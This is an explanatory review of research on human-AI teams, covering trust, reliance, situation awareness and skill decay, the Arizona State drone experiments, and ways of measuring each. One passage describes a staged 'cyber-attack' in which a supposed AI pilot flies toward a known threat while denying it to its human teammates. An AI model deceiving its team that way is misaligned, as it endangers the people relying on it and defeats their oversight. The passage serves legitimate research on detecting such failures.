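# How Working with AI Team Members Affects Human Trust, Skills and Situation Awareness

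## What is an AI team member, and why might it change the people who work with it?

A human-AI team is at least one person and at least one artificial intelligence (AI) system working towards a shared goal. The AI counts as a team member, or teammate, when it has its own role, acts partly on its own initiative, and depends on the people in the team as they depend on it. Many older papers call this a human-autonomy team. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025, in settings including aviation, military operations, emergency response, hospitals and video games.

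For most of those years, AI teammates were found mainly in laboratories, but they are now products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a version of the AI model Claude that joins a channel in the workplace chat program Slack. Anyone in the channel can give it a task, and everyone can see what it is working on. If the team switches on its "ambient" mode, it also posts unprompted, flagging information and following up on threads that have gone quiet. Researchers at Google studied a similar system, Team Agent, which more than 20 teams at one technology company adopted over five months. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports that Team Agent had its own account, so a team could give it access to documents as it would a new colleague. It could also file bug reports based on a chat discussion without being asked.

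People who work beside such a system may trust it too much or too little. They may also lose track of what is happening, and lose skills or never acquire them.

### Tool, automation, team member

Pilots' lives depend on the decisions an autopilot makes, but they hardly think about it once they have set a heading and an altitude. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, ask how the same pilot would feel about flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone instead of a trusted human wingman, and guess that the pilot would be afraid. The autopilot does one rigid task that the pilot can easily verify, but the drone would choose its own actions, so the pilot would have to give up control and trust it to help when trouble comes.

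Lyons and colleagues distinguish conventional automation, which does a narrow task its designers specified in advance, from autonomous systems, which have some authority to direct their own actions and can respond to situations their designers did not foresee. They consider an autonomous system a team member only if it also communicates, people can tell what it intends to do, both sides share an understanding of the task and of who does what (a "shared mental model"), and each side needs the other's work. A warehouse cart that plans its own routes around people, for example, can be autonomous without being their teammate.

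Reviewers have used such lists to decide which studies to include. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, gives the criteria that one review used to select 76 studies: members work interdependently towards a common goal, and the AI has a unique role and a significant degree of agency. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, require much more, including shared situation awareness and trust within the team. But if a group without trust is not a team by definition, researchers cannot ask whether people trust their AI teammate. They can ask this under the criteria McNeese gives, which don't require trust.

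Many experiments do not meet even the narrow conditions. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams and found five quite different kinds of team. In one paper, a person and a face-recognition system decide who may enter a building. In another, two people and an AI carry out aerial reconnaissance. According to Qadri and colleagues' summary, in nearly half of this literature one person and one AI take turns, and the person always starts. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, conclude that many AI "team members" in experiments are better viewed as tools. So a finding about an AI that makes suggestions while a person decides may not apply to an agent that speaks up unasked in a team's chat.

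### The quarrel over the word "teammate"

Some researchers want to stop using the word "teammate" for machines. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book *Human-Centered AI*, prefers "tele-bots" and "supertools". One objection is that only people, never computers, are legally or morally liable. Another is that engineers who picture a teammate tend to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better. Shneiderman's example is a rescue robot that sent its operators text messages describing the scene in front of its camera, when they could have learned more, and faster, from a photo or video. Shneiderman also cites Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who had come to think that robots fail as teammates because the label raises expectations that the robots don't meet.

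Others object on moral grounds. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, point out that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, and suggest that respect for human dignity may require a sharp line between real and false peers. Sarkar (2023) argues that talk of "collaboration" with AI misplaces credit by hiding the human labour behind it, much of it in poorer countries.

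People who defend calling an AI a "team member" mostly concede that it is not a person. Richter and Schwabe (2025) argue that it can be a team member without human-like understanding. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, a framework for combining human and AI strengths, makes the same argument and adds that calling AI a prospective teammate makes it more urgent to decide who has authority over what. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) takes a position in between, likening the AI to a working dog. The dog's handler treats it as a partner, does not expect it to be as predictable as a hammer, and is responsible for what the pair does.

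Shneiderman is right about responsibility, and the defenders do not really dispute it. But "tool" is a poor description of a system that files a bug report without being asked. Qadri and colleagues use "teammate" without implying personhood, which seems a sensible compromise, but the word can still do harm. Team Agent's developers instructed it to adopt a friendly, social persona so that people would engage with it as a teammate and not merely as a tool. In such a case, people respond partly to the label, which may itself change how much they trust the system.

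### Trust, awareness and skill

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. For example, someone who leaves their house keys with a neighbour for a week trusts the neighbour to feed the cat, even though the neighbour may forget and the owner will not be there to notice.

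*Reliance* is whether a person accepts, checks or overrides the AI's output or action. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance, particularly where a system is too complex to understand fully, but a person's reliance can differ from their trust. A driver who is late may follow a satnav she distrusts because she has no time to look at a map. It is *over-reliance* if she follows wrong directions into a closed street, and *under-reliance* if she ignores a correct detour and sits in a traffic jam.

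*Trust calibration* is how closely a person's trust in an AI matches the trust it deserves in the case at hand. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, explain that drivers' trust partly determines when they let a self-driving car drive, so that trust should match what the car can do. A well-calibrated driver might let the car steer on a dry motorway but trust it less in snow and take the wheel.

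The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of *situation awareness*, which has three levels: perceiving what is in one's surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a cyclist sees a parked car with someone at the wheel, understands that the person is about to get out, and expects the door to swing into the lane.

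*Team situation awareness* is the degree to which every team member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. For example, a guest with a nut allergy is still in danger if the waiter knows about the allergy but the cook does not. The National Academies' committee saw considerable potential for such gaps in human-AI teams, because people and AI systems draw on different inputs and are likely to interpret them differently.

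*Skill decay* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Writers often call it "deskilling" when they attribute it to AI. For example, a driver who used to parallel-park easily may struggle to do it in an ordinary car after five years of owning one that parks itself. *Skill formation* is learning a skill for the first time. The driver's son, who learned to drive in the self-parking car, may never have learned to parallel-park. A lost skill and a skill never learned both go unnoticed until the machine is gone, so researchers look at *unaided performance*, which is how well a person does the task without the AI.

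### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic reason to expect trouble dates from 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote *Ironies of Automation*, about industrial plants in which computers were taking over control from human operators. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe an irony in this sense as a solution that enlarges the problem.

The argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them. The designer automates the easy parts of the job and leaves the operator with the harder tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

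Taking over from an automated system requires practised skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may be a beginner again when they have to take over. By then something is wrong with the plant, and the job demands more skill than usual. Operators must also use their knowledge of how the plant behaves often to retrieve it well, and they develop that knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Her paper therefore covered both skill decay and skill formation, four decades before they became concerns about chatbots.

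The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. People controlling a plant manually keep a running set of predictions and decisions in their heads, which takes time to build. Operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get the feel of the process. Someone who must act quickly after the automatic system fails doesn't have that time. Researchers use the term *out-of-the-loop problem* for the slow or poor response that results.

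Bainbridge thought it humanly impossible for operators to keep paying close attention, because even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. Keeping a log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And where a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check the decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on human training.

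Bainbridge based this argument on what psychologists knew about skill and attention. But operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of practice, Bainbridge observed, so the danger grows as the machine gets better. It is less clear whether the argument applies to AI teammates. The operators Bainbridge described supervised a process that mostly ran without them. An AI team member relies on its human colleagues for some things and exchanges messages with them, which might keep them involved. However, the automation of 1983 mainly left diagnosis and planning to people, and an AI can now do much of both.

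### The Arizona State drone task

In a long-running series of experiments from a research programme at Arizona State University, people work with an AI on a task that no team member can do alone. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) describes the simulator they use. A team of three flies a simulated drone and tries to take good photographs of as many targets as possible. The members communicate only by text message.

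The navigator sends the pilot the flight plan, point by point. The pilot flies the drone and negotiates altitude and airspeed with the photographer, who needs particular values for each picture. The photographer sets the camera, takes the shot, compares it with a folder of good examples and tells the other two whether it is good enough. Then the drone can move on. If one message comes late, everyone waits or the team misses the target. A mission lasts 40 minutes and normally has 11 to 13 targets; the final mission in each experiment has 20.

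The navigator and the photographer are always human. The pilot's seat is where the experiments differ:

| Experiment | Who was the pilot? | Teams | Missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A participant. In half the teams, the other two believed the pilot was an AI | 20 | 5 |
| Second | A real AI program, a participant or a trained experimenter, in ten teams each | 30 | 5 |
| Third | A trained experimenter posing as an AI | 20 | 10 |

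The first and third experiments used the *Wizard of Oz method*, in which a hidden human plays the part of the AI. In the first experiment, the navigator and photographer in half the teams believed that the pilot was an AI. They never saw the pilot, even during breaks, and the pilot did not know that they believed this. In the other half, all three members saw each other and knew that the pilot was a fellow participant. Since the pilot wrote ordinary English in both halves, the design comes close to isolating the effect of *believing* that a teammate is an AI. In the third experiment, the experimenter sat in a separate room and used a limited vocabulary to imitate the real program from the second. That program could not cope with ambiguous messages and sometimes malfunctioned when it received one.

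The method allows researchers to study an AI that nobody can yet build, and to control what it does. It cannot show how a real system would fail, because it includes only the errors the experimenters thought of. The studies are also dated, because the pilot used stilted language and present-day AI systems converse fluently. The participants were students paid $10 an hour, not professional drone crews.

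In the third experiment, the researchers deliberately caused three kinds of problem and gave each team a limited time to recover. In an *automation failure*, the pilot's or photographer's display lost or garbled some information, such as the distance to the next point. In an *autonomy failure*, the supposed AI pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what a teammate needed. In the *cyber-attack*, near the end of the last mission, the pilot flew the drone to a site the team knew to be a threat while denying it.

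To stop it, the two humans had to doubt a teammate that had worked with them for ten missions, notice where the drone was really going, and know the job well enough to step in. Researchers can test the first two in a few hours in a simulator. Skills take longer to fade, so the evidence on them has to come from elsewhere, including hospitals and software work. The questions are whether people trust an AI team member as much as it deserves and no more, whether they still know what is going on when it acts for them, and whether they can do the work, or ever learn to do it, without the AI.

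## How are trust, situation awareness and skill measured?

Nobody can observe trust, awareness or skill directly. Researchers infer them from people's answers and behaviour, and the methods often disagree.

### Trust questionnaires

Researchers commonly measure trust by asking people about it. Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published the standard checklist for trust in automation in 2000. It has 12 statements about a system, each rated from 1 to 7. Five express distrust ("I am wary of the system") and most of the others express confidence. Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12. According to an Air Force Research Laboratory report from the same year, researchers must measure trust to study how it affects the use of a system.

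The average treats distrust as the opposite of trust, which some researchers dispute. A nurse may find an AI dependable in general and still be wary of it with rare drugs. Her average would fall in the middle, near the average of someone with no opinion.

Other questionnaires are based on a model of trust between people. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as the willingness to be vulnerable to someone. In their model, this depends on whether the other person seems to be competent ("ability"), care about our interests ("benevolence") and keep to principles we accept ("integrity"). Researchers adapt items based on this model by replacing the manager in the original with "the AI teammate". Items about ability carry over easily, but a low rating for benevolence is harder to interpret, because the participant may think either that the AI is working against them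 or that software cannot care about anyone.

A trust scale written for people may not suit an AI teammate, and one written for automation may leave out teamwork. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025), presented to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, addressed this problem by examining existing scales in human-AI teams. A scale is sensitive if its score changes when trust changes. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question, in a scenario about sorting COVID-19 patients by urgency, and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. If sensitivity is the criterion, a long questionnaire may not be worth the extra effort.

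In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared Jian's checklist with a newer scale by Eric Chancey and colleagues and concluded that the two measure distinct constructs. Trust scores from different experiments are therefore not necessarily comparable, even when both scales register a change.

The timing of the question matters too. Some questionnaires ask about a person's general tendency to trust technology, others about their trust in one system just after using it. Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, point out that a survey during a task distracts people from it, while one at the end may capture only their overall judgment. A pilot whose trust collapsed and recovered could give the same final rating as one whose trust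 never changed. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, add that people reporting their own trust may give the answer they think looks good.

### Behaviour and brain activity

Researchers can also measure trust by watching what people do instead of asking them. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, list the behaviors they consider most useful to measure in aviation. An operator may take the automation's suggestion (compliance), hand it a task she could do herself (delegation) or override it (intervention). Researchers also record how long she leaves it on and how fast she reacts to its alerts. These measures don't interrupt the operator, but they are ambiguous, because an operator who leaves the automation on may trust it or may just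 be busy with other tasks.

Bales and colleagues tried to infer trust from the electroencephalogram (EEG), the electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. Ten students wore a 62-electrode cap for about an hour while working with a simulated robot arm in a scenario set on the International Space Station. Each student queued coloured cubes in the requested order, and the arm placed them on a rack. The arm's accuracy switched between 90% and 30% without warning. The students moved a slider between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust) whenever their trust changed.

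The researchers then built a separate model for each student to predict the slider's position from the EEG. The models seemed to work better with measures of how activity in distant parts of the brain rose and fell together than with signal strength alone.

This could provide a continuous reading without interruptions. But the slider was the models' only measure of trust, so any error in the students' own reports carries over to the models. The EEG may also be picking up people's surprise or annoyance when a robot drops a cube in the wrong place. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their study because the ones they had reviewed reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

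### Do people who report more trust rely more?

Trust ratings mostly predict people's reliance poorly, though they should predict it if trust guides reliance, as Lee and See hold. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, and found that the correlation across people was on average "quite low".

Ranes and colleagues studied 17 military aviators and found that neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their score on Jian's checklist predicted how they used automation. In each of four trials, the aviators handled four simulated flight tasks at once and could switch on automation for any of them. The type of task did predict their use of automation, and so did workload, since they accepted the automation's prompts more often when they were busier. With such a small sample, the study could easily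 have missed a moderate link between trust and use.

Trust can even be low when reliance is high. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who distrusted AI because of its false statements and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily. They had more confidence in human experts but faced social barriers to asking them.

An older experiment found the opposite. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators of a simulated industrial process used the automation when they trusted it and switched to manual control when they distrusted it, and trust and use were highly correlated. Both results may be right, because trust and use can rise and fall together in each person yet show little connection when different people are compared. For example, an operator who loses faith in a controller may turn it off, while a colleague who never trusted it much keeps it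 on all day. This is a reason to follow the same person from one decision to the next, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does. It collects a trust rating after every decision and tests whether the rating predicts if the person will accept the AI's next answer.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

To tell whether people's trust in an AI was deserved, researchers need to know when the AI was right, because even a perfect measure of trust would show only how much people trusted it.

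In an invented example, Ben sees an AI's answer while deciding whether scans show a fracture. The AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Ben follows it in 76 of those 80 and in 12 of the 20 it gets wrong.

- Over-reliance = wrong AI answers followed ÷ all wrong AI answers = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%
- Under-reliance = right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers = 4 ÷ 80 = 5%
- Joint accuracy = (right AI answers followed + wrong AI answers rejected) ÷ all cases = (76 + 8) ÷ 100 = 84%

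The last formula works because there are only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. Ben and the AI together do better than the AI alone, which scores 80%, because he corrects eight of its wrong answers and changes only four of its right answers to wrong ones.

Now suppose Ben rates his trust in the AI at 80 out of 100. That matches its accuracy exactly, so on average his trust looks perfectly calibrated. Yet he accepts most of its mistakes. Ana and Cleo could give the same rating, and like Ben they follow the AI 88 times in 100:

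| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 8 | 40% | 0% | 92% |
| Ben | 76 | 12 | 60% | 5% | 84% |
| Cleo | 70 | 18 | 90% | 12.5% | 72% |

Ana is fairly good at spotting the AI's mistakes. Cleo follows right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, so she can't tell them apart, and she would do better to accept every answer. An average trust score, or a count of how often each woman agrees with the AI, would not show this difference.

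These formulas also have a weakness. When Ben gives the same wrong answer as the AI, the AI may have misled him, or he may have made the same mistake by himself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes an alternative that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The person answers alone first, then sees the AI's answer and may switch.

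Suppose Ben does this and is right in 74 cases on his own. In 20 cases he is wrong and the AI is right, and he switches to the AI's answer in 16 of them. In 14 cases he is right and the AI is wrong, and he keeps his own answer in 8 of them.

- Relative AI reliance = switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right = 16 ÷ 20 = 80%
- Relative self-reliance = right answers kept against the AI ÷ cases where only the person was right = 8 ÷ 14 = 57%

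The AI led Ben to change a right answer to a wrong one six times. In the other six cases where he followed its wrong answer, he had already made the same mistake.

Published rates of over-reliance do not always use the same denominator. The formula Raees and Papangelis give divides the number of times a person abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one by the number of times the person and the AI initially disagreed. For Ben that is 6 ÷ 34, or 18%, although the same behaviour gave 60% in the earlier calculation.

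Twenty of the 22 experiments asked participants to answer before seeing the AI's answer. Few people write down their own answer first at work, and having to do so may make participants more independent. The formulas also require a known right answer and a clear choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI output often has no single right answer. If an AI team member drafts a plan and a colleague keeps half of it, researchers must decide what to count before they can calculate any of these rates.

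### Situation awareness

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies and counted 38 tools. The tool with the most supporting evidence is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a "freeze probe" that Endsley developed for simulators.

Researchers first work out what a person in a given role needs to know and write questions about it. They then stop the simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict and blank the screens. In the drone task, they could ask the photographer how fast the drone is flying (perception), whether that speed suits the next picture (comprehension) and whether the drone will reach the right altitude before the target (projection). They check the answers against what was happening in the simulation, which then resumes.

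Moens and colleagues recommend at least two or three freezes per scenario, three to six minutes apart and none in the first three minutes. Each should last no more than two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 questions. They also advise against adding up the scores for the three levels, because a person can read every dial correctly and still fail to predict what will happen next.

A freeze may disturb the awareness it is meant to measure. For example, a question about altitude could remind the photographer to check it. Researchers also cannot freeze a real operation.

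The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a "real-time probe", measures situation awareness without freezing the task. The screens stay on, and the participant answers one question at a time. Researchers record response time as well as accuracy, because someone who knows where to find a fact will answer sooner than someone who has to search. Participants can put off a question until a convenient moment, so they answer when they are least busy, which is when their awareness is likely to be best. SPAM scores also correlate with workload, so a slow answer may come from an overloaded person who knows what is going on.

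Endsley compared the two methods in a 2021 meta-analysis. A method counted as sensitive in a study if it detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had reason to expect, such as between two displays. Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT was sensitive in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended, while SPAM was sensitive in 64% of studies. Surprisingly, SPAM was also more disruptive. It harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that checked, while SAGAT did neither in the 11 studies that checked.

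These figures favour SAGAT, but they come from its inventor, and Moens and colleagues note that all the evidence they found for its validity comes from her reviews. This is less of a concern because the studies themselves are by many different researchers. Critics of the meta-analysis have also argued that its selection of statistically significant results can exaggerate how well awareness predicts performance. Counting detected differences also penalises an instrument for correctly finding no difference when the researchers were wrong to expect one.

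The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much easier to use. After the task, participants rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available (supply). The score is understanding − (demand − supply), so ratings of 6, 5 and 4 give 6 − (5 − 4) = 5.

People can't report what they failed to notice, so a driver who never saw a cyclist will rate her awareness as high as if there had been no cyclist. Most studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between SART and the probes. SART scores correlate with confidence and workload, and people who performed well tend to rate their awareness higher, regardless of how aware they were. SART is still useful alongside SAGAT because together they can show when someone is confident but wrong, which puts them in more danger than if they knew they had lost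 track.

Eye tracking records where people look, for how long and in what order. It runs continuously and requires no action from the participant. However, it mostly measures perception, and does so incompletely, since people can look at a dial without taking in the reading. Of ten studies that used both eye tracking and SAGAT or a variant, four found that at least one gaze measure correlated with the probe scores.

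Some researchers combine instruments because each captures something different. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues assessed 24 US Army aviators with SAGAT, SART, eye tracking, a trust questionnaire and records of how they used the automation. A display that explained the automation changed how the aviators scanned the screen, but they understood and predicted more without it, which eye tracking alone would not have shown.

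### Awareness of a whole team

Researchers can give SAGAT to every team member and compare the answers. The National Academies' committee distinguishes team situation awareness from *shared situation awareness*, the degree to which members have the same understanding of what they all need to know. Two people can share a mistake, so researchers have to check the answers against the facts as well as against each other.

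The Arizona State researchers staged failures and attacks, and for each one scored the team 1 if it recovered in time and 0 if it did not. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* calls this score team situation awareness.

One objection is that this score measures performance rather than awareness. Moens and colleagues call it an error to assume that awareness leads directly to performance, and *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* raises the same doubt about performance-based measures. In the cyber-attack, for example, the navigator might see that the drone is heading for the threat and warn the photographer, but run out of time because the pilot denies that the drone is heading there. The team would score 0 although both humans knew what was happening. A team could also score 1 by asking the right question for the wrong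 reason.

The researchers reply that a team's cognition lies in how its members interact, so it can't be measured by adding up what each one knows. Knowledge is no use to the team if it never reaches the person who needs it, and the score detects this failure where individual probes may not. It also avoids freezing the task.

That is a good reason to record whether teams recover, but "recovery" would be a better name for the score. A team can score 0 because nobody noticed the problem, because someone noticed and told nobody, or because everyone knew and could not fix it. These failures need different remedies. The text messages can help distinguish them because they show who raised the problem, when and with whom.

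### Skill

People's performance with an AI is a poor measure of what they can do alone. In the scan example, someone who accepted every AI answer without looking at the scans would score 80%, and an expert who ignored the AI might score the same. If the developers raised the AI's accuracy to 95%, the first person's score would rise by 15 points even though she had learned nothing.

Researchers therefore need to test people without the AI. A single unaided test shows what a person can do now, but not whether a low score reflects a skill they lost or one they never had, or whether the AI contributed to it.

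An earlier test shows whether the person once had the skill. Suppose a group of radiologists read 85% of scans correctly without help, work with an AI for six months, and then read 79% correctly without it. The lower score could mean they lost skill, but the second set of scans may have been harder, or they may have put in less effort because they had come to expect help. Repeated testing can also hide a loss, since people get better at a test by taking it.

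A control group lets researchers adjust for most of these explanations. If similar radiologists worked without the AI for the same six months and fell from 85% to 83%, two of the six points lost by the AI group have some other cause, and the estimated effect of the AI is four points. This estimate depends on the groups being alike. Random assignment makes that likely, but in many workplaces the keenest people try the AI first, and they may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Even in a randomised trial, a disrupted habit may look like lost skill. Someone used to seeing the AI's marks on a scan may be slow on the first day without them and fine a week later, so it is worth testing more than once.

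Beginners have no skill to lose, so researchers study skill formation by comparing groups rather than looking for a fall in scores. Some beginners practise with the AI and others without it, and then everyone takes a test alone. Scores during practice are misleading because the AI does part of the work. A test straight after practice is better, but it may measure what is still fresh in people's minds.

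A delayed retention test, given days or weeks later, shows how much of a skill people have kept. It should use new problems, or it will test memory for the old answers. Researchers can't control what participants do in between. Some drop out, and others may practise or go back to using an AI. A good result also doesn't prove that people could use the skill in an emergency, when they are tired or frightened.

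Testing people without the AI matters where the AI can fail or where they are supposed to catch its mistakes. It matters less for a tool they will always have. Few employers, for example, care whether an accountant can manage without a spreadsheet. Researchers can test the ability to catch mistakes more directly by planting errors in the AI's output, although someone who misses them may lack the skill or may not have looked.

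Raees and Papangelis found that experiments on reliance rarely measure deskilling. An intervention could therefore improve the decisions people make with the AI while their own ability declines unnoticed.

### What laboratory experiments can show

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, mostly recruited online, and 45% gave them tasks unrelated to their expertise. The drone experiments used students. Using such participants weakens measures of trust in particular, because trust involves vulnerability and a student loses nothing when a simulated drone misses a photograph. Students also can't be used to study the decay of professional skills they don't have, though they are suitable for studying skill formation because they are still learning.

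Even the longest of the drone experiments involved less than seven hours of missions, which is enough to see trust change but far too little for an established skill to fade. Researchers also have to make the AI fail often to observe how people respond to errors in so little time. If an AI errs in 1% of cases, a researcher needs about 2,000 cases to collect the 20 errors in Ben's example. Bales and colleagues' robot arm was sometimes wrong 70% of the time. People who have just seen several failures are likely to be more watchful than those who have seen none for months, so laboratory studies may well underestimate over-reliance on systems that rarely fail.

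In the first drone experiment, the supposed AI was another student who was new to the task, so it made a beginner's mistakes and could improve as a beginner does. Trust ratings from such a study describe how people judge a human's work when they believe a machine did it. They are useful for studying that belief but much less useful for studying calibration, because people can learn to recognise a real system's typical errors only if the experiment contains them.

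Comparisons between groups are more reliable than each group's numbers. If researchers randomly assign people to two versions of an AI and one group over-relies more, the version is probably the cause, even if the participants are students. But the rate of over-reliance may be quite different in a hospital.

Kargarnovin and colleagues call for more studies that follow teams over time in their real settings. Such studies can observe professionals using AI for months in work with real stakes, but researchers give up much of the control they have in a laboratory. People at work decide for themselves when to use the AI, and often nobody finds out whether the AI was right.

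## Does trust in an AI teammate rise or fall with experience?

Trust in an AI teammate can rise or fall with experience, depending mostly on how much people trust it at the start and how often they then see it fail. Someone who expects an AI to be nearly perfect will probably lose some trust in it, while someone who expects little of the same AI may gain some.

### First impressions

People trust or distrust a teammate before it has done anything. The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022) describes Hoff and Bashir's framework, which divides trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust, *situational trust* depends on the circumstances, and *learned trust* comes from what the person knows about the system. For example, a nurse who likes new technology may trust a hospital's AI on its first day, trust it less during an emergency, and change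 her mind after a month of seeing its mistakes.

Some of that knowledge comes from other people. In an experiment by Gall and Stanton (2024), reported in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, people trusted a software partner significantly more if it had a good reputation. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, consider teams that form in an emergency, such as firefighters who must work with an unfamiliar robot. Such teams need *swift trust*, which they can base only on cues such as the robot's appearance, a certificate, or their opinion of the fire service that supplied it.

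*Understanding the Effect of Expectation Disconfirmation on Trusting Intention in Human-AI Teams* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that people became less willing to trust an AI teammate when it did worse than they expected. They also became less willing to trust it when it did better than expected, which did not happen with a human teammate. Perhaps an AI that surprises people in either direction seems unpredictable.

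### Is a new AI teammate trusted less than a new human?

In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) asked 127 people to imagine being the marketing expert in a team organising a book tour. The team's data analyst had left, and a replacement called Dawn was joining. Everyone read the same account of Dawn's skills, award and feedback from colleagues, but 59 read that Dawn was an AI and 68 that Dawn was a human.

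| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 3.75 | 4.02 |
| Cognitive trust | 4.24 | 4.28 |
| Affective trust | 3.58 | 4.02 |

*Cognitive trust* is confidence that a teammate is capable and reliable. *Affective trust* is faith in a teammate's good intentions, and one of the questions used to measure it was whether people could talk freely about their difficulties. Participants had almost the same confidence in the AI's competence as in the human's, but significantly less affective trust in the AI.

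Participants also chose how the team should handle two situations, one of which was dividing up tasks. Leaving the decision to a supervisor counted as low trust, and deciding together counted as high trust. The two groups made similar choices, but this is weak evidence that they would treat an AI and a human alike. The average score was only 0.58 out of 4, so most people chose the low-trust options whether Dawn was an AI or a human, and the scores were almost unrelated to the trust ratings. Nobody worked with Dawn, so the experiment measured only first impressions.

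Gall and Stanton tested whether an AI's appearance and rank matter. Thirty-one people played a game in which they guided aircraft past a danger zone while an AI teammate suggested routes. The AI's picture showed either a man in an army shirt, who also greeted the players aloud, or a machine. Each wore one, two or three stars to show its rank, and the players held a two-star rank. All six versions had the same error rates.

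The odds that participants accepted a suggestion were about a third lower for machine-like teammates than for human-like ones. The odds were about one and a half times as high for one-star teammates as for three-star ones, although the researchers had expected people to trust a superior more. However, participants did not see the three-star teammates as any more of a leader than the others, so the stars may not have conveyed rank. The analysis also treats 8,195 decisions by only 31 people as independent evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are. It counts ignored suggestions as distrust, but someone with eight aircraft to guide in 40 seconds may not have had time to look at them.

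An earlier study with the same game found no significant effect of human likeness. Gall and Stanton review another study, in which people trusted human-like agents less at first but also lost less trust when the agents made mistakes. A teammate's appearance may therefore affect both initial trust and how fast it changes.

### How each success or failure changes trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. In their model, the predicted level of trust, between 0 and 1, is

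trust = α ÷ (α + β)

After each success, α increases by *s*, and after each failure, β increases by *f*. People differ in *s*, *f* and the starting values of α and β.

Suppose Maya starts with α = 60 and β = 40, so her trust is 60%. Let *s* = 20 and *f* = 50, as in Guo and Yang's illustration. If the AI succeeds at its first task, her trust rises to 80 ÷ 120, or 67%. If it fails, her trust drops to 60 ÷ 150, or 40%.

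Later events matter less, because the totals have grown. If Maya had reached α = 600 and β = 400, her trust would still be 60%, but a failure would lower it only to 57%. If the AI succeeds in a constant share *r* of its tasks, her trust eventually settles at

*r* × *s* ÷ (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

For an AI that is right 90% of the time, this is 18 ÷ (18 + 5), or 78%. Maya's trust will therefore tend to rise from 60% towards 78%. If her colleague Tom works with the same AI and has the same *s* and *f* but starts at 95%, his trust will tend to fall towards 78%. Whether a study finds that trust rises or falls with experience will therefore depend on whether it recruits people like Maya or people like Tom.

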